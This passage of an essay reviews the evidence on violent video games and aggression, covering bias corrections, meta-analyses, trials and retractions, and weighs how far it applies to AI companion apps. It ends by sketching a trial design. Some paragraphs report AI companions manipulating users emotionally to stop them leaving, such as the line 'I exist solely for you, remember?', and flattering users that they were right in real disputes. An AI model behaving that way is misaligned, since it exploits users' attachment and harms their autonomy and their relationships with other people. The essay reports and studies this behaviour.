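Trim-and-fill begins with a plot of each study's result against its precision. Without bias, the points form a symmetrical funnel, with large studies close to the true effect and small ones scattered on both sides. Publication bias leaves one side emptier because small studies with low results are missing. The researcher removes the highest results until the rest look symmetrical, and finds the centre of those that remain. The researcher then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side of that centre, and averages all the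 results.

Trim-and-fill works if the missing studies are the ones with the lowest results. But journals tend to reject results for not being significant, which leaves out a different set of studies. In the example with 50 people per group, the true effect is 0.10 but every published result is above 0.39. However many studies the researcher removes, the centre of the rest stays above 0.39, so trim-and-fill can't bring the estimate below that.

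A second method fits a line through the studies:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

Egger's test checks whether b₁ differs from zero, which would mean that less precise studies find larger effects. b₀ is the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. In the example, the small studies average 0.48 with a standard error of 0.2, and the large ones average 0.17 with a standard error of 0.063. A line through those two points gives a b₀ of 0.02, much too low. A common variant uses the square of the standard error and gives 0.13, slightly too high. The method also needs studies of quite different sizes, and a real difference between studies can look like bias. If small experiments used bloodier games than large ones, they might find larger effects even if journals published everything.

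The third method, p-curve, uses only significant results, so missing nonsignificant ones don't affect it. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If games had no effect, the significant p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and a fifth of them would be below 0.01. If the true effect were 0.48 and each group had 50 people, about 64% would be below 0.01. With groups of that size and a true effect of 0.10, only about 26% would be, so an almost flat curve would mean that the published average is far too high.

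However, seven studies are too few to distinguish 26% from 20%. P-curve's estimate will also be too low if researchers try several scores, as the noise-blast task allows, and stop at the first significant one, because this produces many p-values just under 0.05. If the true effect varies between studies, the estimate will be too high, because studies of larger effects are more likely to be significant.

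### Reanalysing the 2010 experiments

Anderson and colleagues reported little publication bias, but *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* (Hilgard, 2016) points out that they used only the trim-and-fill method. *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder, 2017) applied a wider range of methods to the same data and found substantial bias in the experiments on aggressive feelings and behaviour.

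For aggressive behaviour in the best experiments, the simple average effect was 0.21. Trim-and-fill lowered it only to 0.18, and p-curve to 0.08. Hilgard's team concluded that the true effect was at most 0.15 and could be as low as 0.02. If it is 0.08, most of these experiments were much too small to detect it reliably.

Hilgard and colleagues also challenged the argument about rigour. The experiments that met the 2010 quality criteria did not show larger effects after correction, but they did show more signs of bias. The researchers suggest that these studies may have been selected for their statistically significant results. This could happen without dishonesty, since a reviewer convinced that games cause aggression may look harder for faults in an experiment that found no effect.

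In the reanalysis, correlations from surveys at a single point in time appeared largely unbiased, so people who play violent games are probably somewhat more aggressive on average, whatever the reason. Too few studies followed people over time to check them for bias.

Sven Kepes, Brad Bushman and Anderson replied with corrections of their own. They accepted that selective publication had distorted the evidence, but they thought the effect was only modestly overstated, because most of their corrected figures were close to the original. Some of that agreement offers little reassurance, because one of their methods was a form of trim-and-fill. But the corrections can't settle how large the effect is either, because they range from 0.02 to 0.15 and all try to infer the missing results from the published ones.

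New experiments avoid much of this problem when researchers preregister them, which means publishing the plan in advance. *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio* (Hilgard et al., 2019), which varied violence and difficulty separately, was one such experiment. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) reports that most of the ten to twelve preregistered studies of violent games that had appeared by 2020 found no effect.

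### Similar numbers, opposite conclusions

An experiment that ends after 15 minutes of play can't show whether games change people lastingly. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) therefore pooled only studies that followed young people for between three months and four years. It included 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants in total. For each study, it estimated how well violent game play predicted later physical aggression, after adjusting for how aggressive participants already were.

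The average effect was a standardised regression coefficient of 0.106, which at this size can be read much like a correlation. Adjusting for everything else the studies allowed lowered it to 0.078, with a margin of error from 0.053 to 0.102. The analysis found no evidence of publication bias.

Drummond and colleagues took most of their studies from this meta-analysis and added others that it had missed or that had appeared since. They preregistered their plan. Across 28 samples and about 21,000 young people, the average effect was 0.059, with a margin of error from 0.034 to 0.084. They found no sign of publication bias either.

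The two margins of error mostly overlap, as expected when so many of the studies are the same. Yet Jay Hull, a researcher on the first project, said in Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018) that it was "clear" that playing violent video games goes with later increases in physical aggression, while Drummond and colleagues wrote that the studies "do not appear to support substantive long-term links".

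Prescott and colleagues and Drummond and colleagues reached opposite conclusions largely because they asked different questions. Prescott's team tested whether the average effect was above zero and found that it was, while Drummond's team found that it did not exceed 0.10, the threshold they had chosen in advance for an effect large enough to matter. Swapping data would hardly have changed their answers, because the 2020 average is also reliably above zero and the fully adjusted 2018 average is also below 0.10, although the upper end of its margin of error is slightly above that threshold.

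The teams also disagree about whether games caused the small link that both found. Drummond and colleagues scored each study out of six, with one point per good practice, such as getting reports from more than one person. The ten samples that scored three or more had an average link of 0.012, which is not reliably different from zero. Some practices affected the result more than others.

| Feature of the study | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
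|---|---|---|
| Standard measure of aggression, scored the same way in every study | 0.026 | 0.113 |
| Measure of aggression validated in clinics | −0.005 | 0.070 |
| Independent ratings of how violent the games were | 0.028 | 0.079 |
| Mention of at least one study with opposing results | 0.032 | 0.114 |

The last row suggests that researchers' expectations may affect what they find. The first three rows suggest that at least some of the link comes from loose measurement. Drummond and colleagues had predicted that better studies would find larger effects, so they had not set out to get this result.

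Studies that used clinically validated questionnaires may also show smaller effects in the table because those questionnaires are designed to pick up serious problems, while games may affect only milder aggression. Only five samples used such a questionnaire, and studies with one good practice tended to have others, so it's hard to tell which practice mattered. The results for individual practices and for the ten best samples were also exploratory. Ferguson, a longtime critic of this research, co-wrote the meta-analysis and ran both of the preregistered studies in it.

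Drummond and colleagues also say that some figures in the 2018 meta-analysis were higher than those in the original papers. They acknowledge that its researchers may have obtained extra analyses from the original teams. In one case the original data were lost, so nobody could check.

If games gradually change people, we might expect longer studies to find larger effects. Prescott and colleagues found some evidence of this, but only in one of their two statistical models. Drummond and colleagues found smaller effects in longer studies, but the trend was so slight that they thought study length made little difference.

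In 2019 Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele reanalysed the rival meta-analyses to look for common ground. They concluded that the results conflict much less than people think, because the effects are mostly harmful but almost always quite small. This describes the published numbers well, but Drummond and Sauer objected in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence* that the reanalysis treats all the meta-analyses as equally sound. If the same flaw pushed every average slightly above zero, their agreement would be as much evidence of the flaw as of an effect. Mathur has replied that the reanalysis was never meant to settle such problems.

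### Two months of Grand Theft Auto

Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely or never played video games to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group played Grand Theft Auto V, which rewards players for using violence to advance. Another played The Sims 3, in which players look after a household, and the third played no game. The researchers tested everyone before the eight weeks, at least a day after the last session, and two months later.

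The players spent about 35 hours playing Grand Theft Auto or 32 hours playing The Sims. The tests measured 52 outcomes covering aggression, empathy, impulsiveness, mood and mental control. Comparing the violent-game group with each of the other groups, at each of the two later testing sessions, took 208 statistical tests. Eight were significant, compared with about ten expected by chance if there were no real effects.

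Only three of the eight results pointed towards harm. Kühn and colleagues compare those three with the ten they expected by chance, but only about half of chance results should point towards harm, so the fair comparison is with five. Neither comparison gives any sign of a general change for the worse.

The trial is less conclusive about small effects. After eight weeks, 25 people remained in the violent game group, 24 in the Sims group and 28 in the group without a game. Judging by the published statistics, only about 40 people were left in each comparison two months later for most outcomes. Kühn and colleagues calculated that they could have detected a correlation of 0.16 in a single test, which would have been enough to find the effects in earlier meta-analyses.

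That calculation looks optimistic. With about 25 people in each group, and scores as stable between tests as theirs were, chance alone can easily move the difference between two groups by 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than the 2010 effect (d of about 0.39). A real effect of that size could easily have gone undetected on any one measure, although with so many measures it would be surprising if none had shown it.

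Kühn and colleagues also calculated how much more likely their data were if the game had no effect than if it had one. This ratio averaged between about 1 and 3, depending on the comparison and the averaging method. That favours no effect only weakly, so the phrase "strong evidence" in the paper's summary goes too far. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, which accepts that the effect exists, cites this trial and similarly argues that some studies will inevitably miss an effect that is typically not large.

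### Empathy after 2,845 killings

Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, tried to fix several weaknesses in the earlier trial by Kühn and colleagues. The games in that trial, Grand Theft Auto and The Sims, differ in much more than violence. Kühn and colleagues also had not controlled how much people played, and Grand Theft Auto players can spend hours driving around without hurting anyone.

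Lengersdorff and colleagues instead assigned 89 young men who had not played violent games for at least a year to play one of two versions of Grand Theft Auto V for seven hours over two weeks. One group had to kill as many characters as possible, and killed an average of 2,845 each. The other had to photograph characters in a version without violence. Participants could earn a bonus of up to €35 for their performance, so the violent group was rewarded for killing.

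Before and after the two weeks, each participant watched another man, who was working with the researchers, receive painful and painless electric shocks. Participants rated how painful each shock was for him and how unpleasant it was for them to watch. The measure of empathy was the difference between their ratings of painful and painless shocks.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the other man's pain about 56 points higher for painful shocks than for painless ones, and their own discomfort 35 points higher. Compared with the photographers, the violent group's empathy fell by about 1.6 points on ratings of the other man's pain and 0.9 on ratings of their own discomfort. The data were 3.1 and 7.7 times more likely, respectively, if the game had no effect than if it reduced empathy. The researchers treated anything above 3 as evidence, so the first result barely meets their threshold.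 The violent group was also no less disturbed by violent pictures.

Lengersdorff and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of d = 0.3. In their simulations, however, the study would detect a harmful effect of that size only 46% of the time using ratings of the other man's pain, compared with 85% using ratings of discomfort. They also scanned participants' brains, but the scans add little because a person's empathy-related brain response at the first session was almost unrelated to their response at the second.

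These results make a large loss of empathy after seven hours of play unlikely, at least in young men. The researchers acknowledge that regular gamers can play for 16 hours in a fortnight and continue for years, and that adolescents or children might be more susceptible. People who want to play a violent game may also respond differently from people who play one for a study. Unlike Kühn and colleagues, the researchers did not test participants again months later, though this matters less because they found no change to track.

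### An effect that looked too large

A result can also be suspiciously large. In *The more you play, the more aggressive you become*, Hasan, Bègue and colleagues (2013) had people play violent or non-violent games for 20 minutes a day on three days. The researchers reported that people who played violent games became more aggressive from day to day and increasingly expected others to be hostile.

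By the third day, the two groups' hostile expectations differed by about 3.5 standard deviations, nearly twice the difference in height between men and women. If that were right, a random player of a violent game would have more hostile expectations than a random player of a non-violent one about 99% of the time, and a total of one hour of play would have had one of the strongest effects in social psychology.

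Hilgard tested whether the effect that Hasan's team reported was plausible by using what he called a maximal positive control. This means doing something that should obviously have a very large effect on the same kind of measure, and treating the result as a rough upper limit. Hilgard showed people film of violent or non-violent gameplay and prompted them much more directly to think of hostile behaviour. The effect was large, but only about half the size of the one Hasan's team had reported. Hilgard concluded that the original study probably contained a serious error.

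Three of the original researchers objected that this was a poor comparison (Bushman, Hasan and Bègue, 2022, *Applied to video game violence, maximal positive controls*). Hilgard's participants had watched a film of about two and a quarter minutes in a single session, while theirs had played for an hour over three days. The researchers expected a large effect because they thought exposure would accumulate. They also said that other studies of media violence had reported even larger effects, and that the proper test would be to repeat their experiment exactly.

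They are right that Hilgard's study was not an exact repeat of theirs, and it can't show what went wrong in the original, if anything did. But if its purpose was to find out how far the measure could move under direct pressure, its participants did not need to play for an hour. The even larger effects reported elsewhere also give their result little support, since those may be wrong too. If effects were this large, researchers would hardly have needed meta-analyses of thousands of people to establish a link.

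The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) also criticised the original paper's description of the study as long-term. The study lasted three days, and he points out that people played again each day, so it measured immediate effects three times and could not show whether anything lasted.

### Retracted papers

Journals have withdrawn several papers in this field after other researchers checked the numbers. One was "Boom, Headshot!?", a 2012 paper co-written by Bushman about whether shooting games improve people's aim with a gun, according to Techdirt's *2012 Research Paper Linking Video Games And Violence Finally Retracted*. Patrick Markey had noticed problems in the data, and he and Malte Elson reported the problems to Ohio State University in January 2015, according to Vice's *Two researchers challenged a scientific study about violent video games*.

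Bushman had also co-written another paper, on violent media and the verbal performance of gifted children. Hilgard raised questions about it that Bushman could not answer. Colleagues in Turkey had collected the key data, and they could not be reached after the government closed their university following a coup attempt. Retraction Watch's *Group whose findings support video game-violence link loses another paper* (2017) reports that the authors and the journal withdrew the paper.

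The largest group of retractions involves papers by Qian Zhang of Southwest University in China, two of which a journal retracted in 2019. In Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts two papers linking exposure to violence to aggressive behavior* (2019), one psychologist describes a pattern of reporting errors and "tables that make no sense". Retraction Watch's *Which takes longer to produce* (2022) reports that Hilgard's checks had led to five retractions by early 2022, one of them after a long delay. Four of the five were of papers by Zhang. In *I tried to report scientific misconduct. How did it go?* (2021), Hilgard writes that the experience showed psychology to be "largely defenseless against unreliable data".

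Unreliable papers can distort a meta-analysis even if nobody hides results. One of Zhang's studies of violent games reported about 3,000 participants, and meta-analyses give large studies the most weight. University of Michigan's *Research linking violent entertainment to aggression retracted* describes a researcher named West who had vague doubts about a Zhang paper but did not think they justified excluding it from a meta-analysis. West later learned that the journal that published the meta-analysis had been investigating the paper at the same time.

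Corrections for publication bias can't repair this, because they rely on each published result being an honest measurement. But a handful of retractions doesn't discredit the more than 100 experiments on violent games, and some of the retracted papers weren't about games and aggression. The retractions do show that the checking depended heavily on a few persistent people, mostly critics of the effect. Nobody seems to have been as determined to check the studies that found no effect.

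### How small is too small

Suppose the harmful effect is real and that d is 0.10, equivalent to a correlation of 0.05. A random player of violent games would then be more aggressive than a random non-player about 53% of the time, a difference too small for any parent to notice. But small shifts matter more at the extremes. If aggression follows a bell curve and everyone moves up by 0.10 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%. Among ten million players, that is about 60,000 more people above that threshold.

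Ozer and Funder (2019) also argue that small effects can add up. They describe a correlation of 0.05 as very small for explaining a single event but "potentially consequential in the not-very-long run". For example, a slightly shorter temper makes little difference to one conversation but could matter over the thousands someone may have in a year.

Both arguments assume that the effect is real, and Ozer and Funder also require a reliable estimate of it. Drummond and colleagues reply that research on games doesn't meet this condition. Teenagers who exaggerate for fun, participants who guess the hypothesis and researchers who choose among several scores could each produce a correlation of 0.05. In their own results, using a standard measure of aggression made a larger difference than the one between 0.06 and zero. Multiplying the average by ten million doesn't help, because it multiplies any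 error too.

They add that in human behaviour almost everything correlates slightly with everything else, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "crud factor". In a large enough survey, even eating potatoes or wearing glasses will have a statistically significant link with young people's mental health. Small correlations from surveys therefore deserve distrust. This problem applies much less to randomised trials, although participants can still guess what a trial is for.

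Researchers can make the dispute more precise by choosing in advance a smallest effect of interest, the size below which a finding would not matter in practice. If the whole margin of error lies below that threshold, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter, which is a stronger claim than failing to find one. Drummond and colleagues did this with a threshold of 0.10, though one of their reviewers wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2. Their margin of error ran from 0.034 to 0.084, so the result would have been inconclusive with a threshold of 0.04.

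Their own cutoff, a correlation of 0.10, is hard to defend on practical grounds alone. It corresponds to a d of 0.20, which on the same assumptions would raise the share of very aggressive people from 2.3% to 3.6%. Few parents or governments would call that too small to matter. The cutoff makes more sense as the smallest effect that researchers can distinguish from errors caused by flaws in these studies. Better measures would lower it, but they would not change how much harm people should accept.

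Organisations have had to decide before researchers agreed. Przybylski and Weinstein write that most of them at first followed the precautionary principle, which allows protection against a plausible risk before the evidence is complete. In 2015 the American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* recounts that many scholars thought the association's wording implied too much certainty.

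An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average shift of 0.10 standard deviations could mean that everyone becomes slightly more aggressive, or that one player in twenty moves up by two standard deviations and nobody else changes. In the second case, the share of very aggressive people would double, to about 4.7%. The meta-analyses would report much the same average in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show who changed, and the trials so far have been too small for that.

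## Whether findings about games apply to companions

Supporters of the three views also disagree about how far research on video games applies to companions. Those who think people keep AI and human company apart can point out that many players have shot thousands of figures on a screen and are no rougher with their families, so an hour of flirting with Ani probably won't change how a user treats their sister. Those who think rewarded conduct becomes habit can reply that talking to Ani resembles talking to a sister much more closely than shooting in a game resembles hurting someone. The comparison matters less on the third view, because a companion can take up a user's evenings even if it is nothing like a shooting game.

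The argument from games combines two inferences. The first, about results, is that since violent games have at most a small average effect on aggression, companions will have at most a small effect on how users treat people. The second, about methods, is that since certain errors misled researchers who studied games, the same errors may mislead researchers who study companions.

### Why the errors carry over more easily

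The small effects of games are a reason to expect small effects from companions only if companions share whatever makes the effects of games small. If those effects are small because pressing a button is poor practice for hurting anyone, we can infer little from them about an app in which users practise conversation.

The inference from methods can hold even if games and companions differ greatly, because it requires only that researchers use similar tools under similar pressures. Researchers who study companions also rely on questionnaires, and surprising results attract attention in their field too. A chat transcript probably allows even more ways to measure an outcome than a noise-blast session does, since a researcher could count questions, compliments or apologies, or have a language model grade it for warmth. Users who are fond of their companions may also guess what a study is about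 and answer defensively, as some players of violent games seem to have done.

These errors can hide real effects as well as create false ones. If people misremember how long they spend with a companion, for example, any link between use and behaviour will usually look weaker than it is. The inference from methods is therefore a reason to distrust weak studies whether or not they find an effect. Third Bit's *Moral Panics and the Video Game Debate* similarly concludes that the history of such panics doesn't make the latest alarm wrong, but knowing it should make people ask harder questions about the evidence.

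The same essay describes how the most lurid examples can dominate a debate. In 1993, US senators held hearings about Mortal Kombat, in which a winner could rip out the loser's spine, and Night Trap, in which vampires drained actresses of blood. The average game at the time involved puzzles, sports or jumping between platforms. Ani attracts attention for similar reasons, but ChatGPT, which some people confide in every night, has no affection meter or outfits to unlock.

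### Speaking instead of shooting

If habits spread between settings that share acts and cues, companions should affect behaviour more than games do. A companion's user speaks in the first person and gets a reply, while a player of Grand Theft Auto controls a character who shoots others. Typing "How did it go?" to Ani is almost the same act as texting it to a sister, but pulling the trigger on a controller is nothing like losing one's temper with her. However, the children who learned to say "bungo" to an animated character mostly didn't say it to an unfamiliar adult, so shared cues may not be enough.

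Companions can also directly reward the behaviour that people fear or hope for. In the General Aggression Model, several steps lead from shooting zombies to snapping at a friend, but a companion that praises contempt for an ex-partner rewards contempt itself. This again suggests a larger effect, at least for contempt. Kindness is more complicated, because many users already enjoy being kind, whereas few players enjoy shooting pedestrians before a game rewards it. The experiments on overjustification suggest that points could reduce users' existing enjoyment of kindness.

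Everyone who plays Grand Theft Auto faces roughly the same incentives, but a companion adapts to each user. A sycophantic companion might encourage a considerate user to be more considerate and a resentful user to be more resentful. If half of users became more patient by 0.2 standard deviations and the other half became less patient by the same amount, the average effect would be zero even though everyone had changed. Adaptation could therefore increase the effect on individuals without increasing the average, so a small average effect would be less reassuring for companions than for games.

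Games usually take place inside a fiction that everyone recognises. Some companion use does too, as when people act out a story with an invented character on Character.AI. But many users also talk about their real lives, and a companion may tell them that they were right to hang up on their sister. Game characters don't usually comment on a player's own life. This difference seems the strongest reason to expect companions to change users more than games do, because it has some direct support. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who were told they were right about a real dispute became less willing to make amends.

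Length of use is a weaker reason than it may seem to doubt that findings about games apply to companions. De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, for minutes to hours. Some of them kept it open while they worked. But many people also play games daily for decades, and Drummond and colleagues found no stronger link between games and aggression in longer studies. Nobody has yet used a companion that runs on a modern language model for ten years, so the effects of very long use are unknown.

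### Knowing that it is an AI, and leaving

Users know that a companion is software, just as players know that the zombies in a game aren't real. This similarity supports applying findings about games to companions. Knowing that a companion is software may keep users from treating it as a guide to how people behave, but the protection is incomplete. Knowing that approval came from an AI didn't weaken its effect on people's willingness to make amends, and in the experiments by Tey and colleagues, the AI label itself made people harsher.

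Users can also delete a companion without a divorce or an awkward conversation, though leaving may still hurt. According to De Freitas, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing a favourite game character, brand, car or voice assistant, but less than losing a pet. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotionally manipulative lines when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics led people to stay longer.

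De Freitas argues that such lines appeal to users' wish to look after others, so that leaving feels like abandoning someone in need. If so, some users may give a companion care that they would otherwise have given to people, a prediction De Freitas offers for researchers to test. This appeal would also distinguish companions from most games, whose characters rarely plead with players not to switch off. But not everyone finds leaving hard, since most people in the three-week Replika trial soon stopped using the app. Even for those who do, the difficulty would show attachment to the app, not a change in how they treat other people.

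The differences suggest that companions could affect behaviour more than games do, but they don't show how much more. If the correlation were three times the average of about 0.06 that Drummond and colleagues found for violent games, it would be about 0.18, which corresponds to only about 3% of the variation between people. Researchers have tested the effects of agreement directly, so they no longer need to infer them from games. The comparison with games is most useful for questions they haven't tested directly, such as the effects of affection meters and whether changes last after people stop using companions.

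### Games that reward helping

Some games reward players for helping, such as Lemmings, in which players save small creatures from marching off cliffs. Ani's points for kindness are more like the rewards in these games than those in shooting games.

In 2009 Douglas Gentile and colleagues reported on games in which players help others. Pupils in Singapore who played more of these games were more helpful, and Japanese children who played more of them became more helpful over the next few months. In an experiment, American students who had just played one were more helpful when choosing puzzles for another student, who could win a prize by solving them. Iten (2018) points out a weakness of such experiments in *Understanding the Impact of In-Game Choices*. Gentile's team compared Super Mario Sunshine and Chibi-Robo with quite different games, including a pinball game, so something other than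 helping could have caused the result.

In *Video games do affect social outcomes* (2014), Greitemeyer and Mügge then pooled 98 studies with 36,965 participants. They concluded that violent games make people more aggressive and less helpful, and that prosocial games, in which players help others, have the opposite effects. They found both patterns in experiments, one-time surveys and studies that followed people over time. *The Playing Brain*, a later review of research on children, accepts the benefits of prosocial games and suggests using them to encourage tolerance.

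Another team could not reproduce the result of one of the best-known experiments. In 2010 Greitemeyer and Osswald had people play Lemmings, Tetris or Lamers (a parody in which players kill the creatures) for eight minutes. The experimenter then spilled some pens and noted who helped to pick them up. Tear and Nielsen (2013) repeated the experiment with Lemmings and Lamers in *Failure to Demonstrate That Playing Violent Video Games Diminishes Prosocial Behavior*.

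| Game | Helped in the original | Helped in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmings (save the creatures) | 67% | 56% (9 of 16) |
| Lamers (kill the creatures) | 28% | 69% (11 of 16) |
| Tetris | 33% | not tested |

The repeat had only 16 people per game, so its margin of error is wide, from a gap of about 46 points in favour of Lamers to 21 points in favour of Lemmings. This range excludes the original gap of 39 points but not a gap of 10 or 15. Tear and Nielsen also ran two experiments with newer games and found no reliable effect of the game in either. The timing of the pen drop did matter. In one experiment, 75% of people helped when the pens fell in the middle of the session, compared with 31% when the session seemed to be over. The experimenter also knew which game each person had played, which could have affected how he dropped the pens.

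Parenting Science's *The effects of video games on altruism* describes another small experiment, in which a man harassed the experimenter. Ten of the 18 people who had played City Crisis, a rescue game, intervened, compared with 4 of the 18 who had played Tetris. This difference is significant at the 0.05 level under a standard chi-squared test (p = 0.04) but not under Fisher's exact test (p = 0.09), which suits small groups better. The same site reports two larger experiments by Anat Shoshani and colleagues, each with more than 185 children. Preschoolers helped and shared more after playing a prosocial game, though the researchers tested them immediately afterwards.

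### Following children who play them

*Video Gaming and Children's Psychosocial Wellbeing* (Lobel, Engels and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 194 children aged 7 to 11 twice, a year apart. According to their parents, children who played cooperatively did not become more or less helpful. But a sample of that size could easily miss a correlation of 0.1.

A project in Singapore followed about 3,000 young people for two years, and its researchers reported that prosocial games increased helping by increasing empathy. But the project's papers scored violent play in different ways, an inconsistency that Public Health Post's *Predicting Youth Aggression* also criticises.

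The choice of control variables matters here, as it did for British teenagers and violent games. Harrington and O'Connell, in *Video games as virtual teachers*, surveyed 538 Irish pupils aged 9 to 15. Those who played more prosocially had slightly less empathy (r = −0.10), and their teachers rated them as slightly less kind and helpful (r = −0.11). After the researchers adjusted for violent play, total playing time and several other factors, the link with empathy became positive (standardised coefficient 0.31). The links with sharing and warm relationships also became positive, but the link with helping was not statistically significant.

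The adjusted results may show a benefit that heavy or violent play had hidden, or they may be an artefact of the scoring. The researchers measured prosocial play by multiplying the hours a pupil spent on each game by how often the pupil helped others in it, and they measured violent play in the same way. A pupil who played all weekend could therefore score highly on both, and the two scores correlated at 0.75. It is difficult to separate the effects of two such similar scores, and small changes in the analysis can change the result. Harrington and O'Connell acknowledge that this may have affected their results. They also left the teachers' ratings out of the adjusted analysis, so the positive links rest on pupils' reports about themselves.

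### Helping a starving man for a weapon

These studies don't show whether rewarding people for helping has any effect beyond that of helping itself. Iten tested this with an online shooting game about escaping from an island of zombies and robots. In the first of two experiments, 171 players met a starving man and could help him, but would lose some health points if they did. Another 99 played without meeting him. Afterwards, all the players could give part of their $1 payment to a malaria charity.

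Players were randomly assigned to meet the man or not. Those who met him gave about 13% of their pay on average, compared with 11% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who met him, the 96 who helped gave 17% and the 75 who refused gave 8%. Players chose whether to help, so this gap may reflect how generous they already were rather than spillover from the game.

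In the second experiment, with 185 players, some of those who helped received a powerful weapon, either as promised or as a surprise. Players who helped and received nothing were about twice as likely to donate as those who got the surprise. This is a fairer comparison, since neither group knew of any weapon when they decided to help. It suggests that the reward weakened the spillover, but the evidence is thin. The difference across all the groups in the share of players who donated was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the amounts donated did not differ reliably. It is also odd that a surprise reward would reduce donations, because in the classic experiment with children who liked drawing, surprise certificates did not reduce their interest in it.

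A similar experiment at Queensland University of Technology did not find that the reward mattered. Players could spend coins they had earned on a bottle of water for Bruce, a thirsty character. According to QUT (2024), 55 players helped him without a reward, 59 got a surprise reward and 61 got one they had been promised. Players who helped were more likely to donate to charity afterwards, whether or not they had received a reward. But almost 200 people took part, so no more than about 25 could have refused to help. Players also chose whether to help, so those who did may already have been more generous.

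Neither experiment provides evidence that players rewarded for kindness in a game become kinder outside it than players whose kindness goes unrewarded. Both measured donations soon after a single good deed, whereas Ani's meter rewarded dozens of kind messages. Repetition might strengthen any effect, or it might make kindness feel more like a way to earn points.

### Whether helpful and harmful effects go together

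Some people doubt that games do harm but accept that they do good, although their reasons for doubt may apply to both. If they object to small samples, artificial tests and selective publication, they should be just as wary of the research on helping, because picking up pens is about as artificial a measure of kindness as noise blasts are of aggression. If they think players keep fiction separate from life, that should apply to saving characters as well as killing them. Przybylski and Weinstein found that how much British teenagers played violent games was unrelated to how aggressive or considerate their carers thought they were.

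There are also good reasons to treat violent and cooperative games differently. Pressing a button to shoot is poor practice for violence, but players who work together online are practising real cooperation. Everyday life also rewards kindness more than aggression, so a helpful habit from a game might outlast a harmful one.

People who accept that games can do harm but doubt that they can help also need a reason. They might argue that rewards weaken the motive for kindness, or that a good deed in a game makes players feel free to behave worse later, which Iten says some studies have found. But they can't easily rely on the General Learning Model, a broader version of the General Aggression Model, because it predicts that players learn whatever a game has them practise. Greitemeyer and Mügge are consistent here because they accept both effects.

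The same choice arises with companions. A company that recommends its companion as practice for shy people can't dismiss fears that users will learn contempt from it by arguing that they keep the app separate from the rest of their lives. Critics who think a chatbot will make users blunter with their families should also expect it to make some users more patient, unless they can explain why only bad manners would carry over.

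## What a credible study would look like

Nobody has run a trial that could show whether a companion's rewards lastingly change how users treat other people. Such a trial would need a companion that rewards one kind of conduct, a comparison that isolates the effect of the reward, and measurements of how users treat people long after the rewards end.

A university team could build a companion character that rambles, loses track of the conversation and repeats its complaints, giving users many chances to be patient. Users would earn points for patient follow-up questions, and the points would unlock outfits. The team would recruit adults who want to try a companion but don't have one, because existing users may already have changed and people with little interest in companions tend to stop using them, as most participants did after the three-week Replika trial.

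### Who gets the points

The team assigns people to four groups by chance.

| Group | Companion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Yes | For patient questions |
| Yoked | Yes | As many as the contingent group, whatever the user does |
| Unrewarded | Yes | None |
| No companion | No | None |

The contingent and yoked groups get the same character, the same warmth and the same number of points, so comparing them isolates the effect of tying points to patience. A difference between the contingent and unrewarded groups, by contrast, might come from the pleasure of collecting points. Comparing the yoked and unrewarded groups measures the effect of that pleasure. Comparing the unrewarded group with people who have no companion measures the effect of the companion without points, including any time it takes from friends.

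Yoking pairs users. If one member of a pair earns four points with the twelfth message of the day, the other gets four points with their own twelfth message the next day, whatever it says. *Attentional bias modification in depression through gaze contingencies and regulatory control* describes a trial of a depression treatment that uses a similar control. People in the treatment group move on to the next picture by looking long enough at, for example, a happy face. The control group sees the pictures for the same length of time wherever they look. The whole treatment group goes first in that trial, but a one-day delay suits a companion trial better because both groups then take part in the same season.

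Yoked users never learn that changing the subject goes unrewarded, because they are sometimes rewarded after doing it. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* raises this objection to experiments with pigeons, in which the unrewarded attempts may themselves change behaviour. The objection matters less here, because withholding rewards for impatience is part of making rewards contingent.

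The psychologist Russell Church described a more awkward flaw in 1964. Suppose users learn nothing from the link between patience and points. They all ask 10 questions a day, except that half are excitable and ask one extra question for every two points they get. In the contingent group, each question earns a point. Excitable users there end up asking 20, because their extra questions earn extra points, so the group averages 15. In the yoked group, an excitable user is equally likely to have a partner who earns 10 points or one who earns 20, and so asks 15 or 20 questions. That group averages 13.75, so the contingent group looks more patient although it has learned nothing. Giving every yoked user the contingent group's average number of points produces the same gap.

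A fifth group could deal with both problems by earning points for something unrelated to patience, such as describing a room. The team might reasonably leave this group out, because it would add thousands of people to the trial and the problems matter less for the main results, which come from conversations with people who award no points.

The team tells neither group the scoring rule. If they knew it, yoked users would soon notice that it was false, and contingent users might decide to become more patient because somebody had told them patience was good. The team also doesn't promise the fourth group later access to the companion, because that would end the comparison early, as it did in the PEACH coaching trial.

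### How users treat other people

Galizzi and Whitmarsh (2019), in *How to Measure Behavioral Spillovers*, define spillover narrowly, as a carry-over between two different behaviours that share a motive. They found 106 studies that used this definition. They criticise researchers for relying too much on what people say they do, which correlates only weakly with what they do. They add that some studies measured intentions or attitudes, which are not strictly spillover, and that few followed participants up. Much of the research on companions has the same faults.

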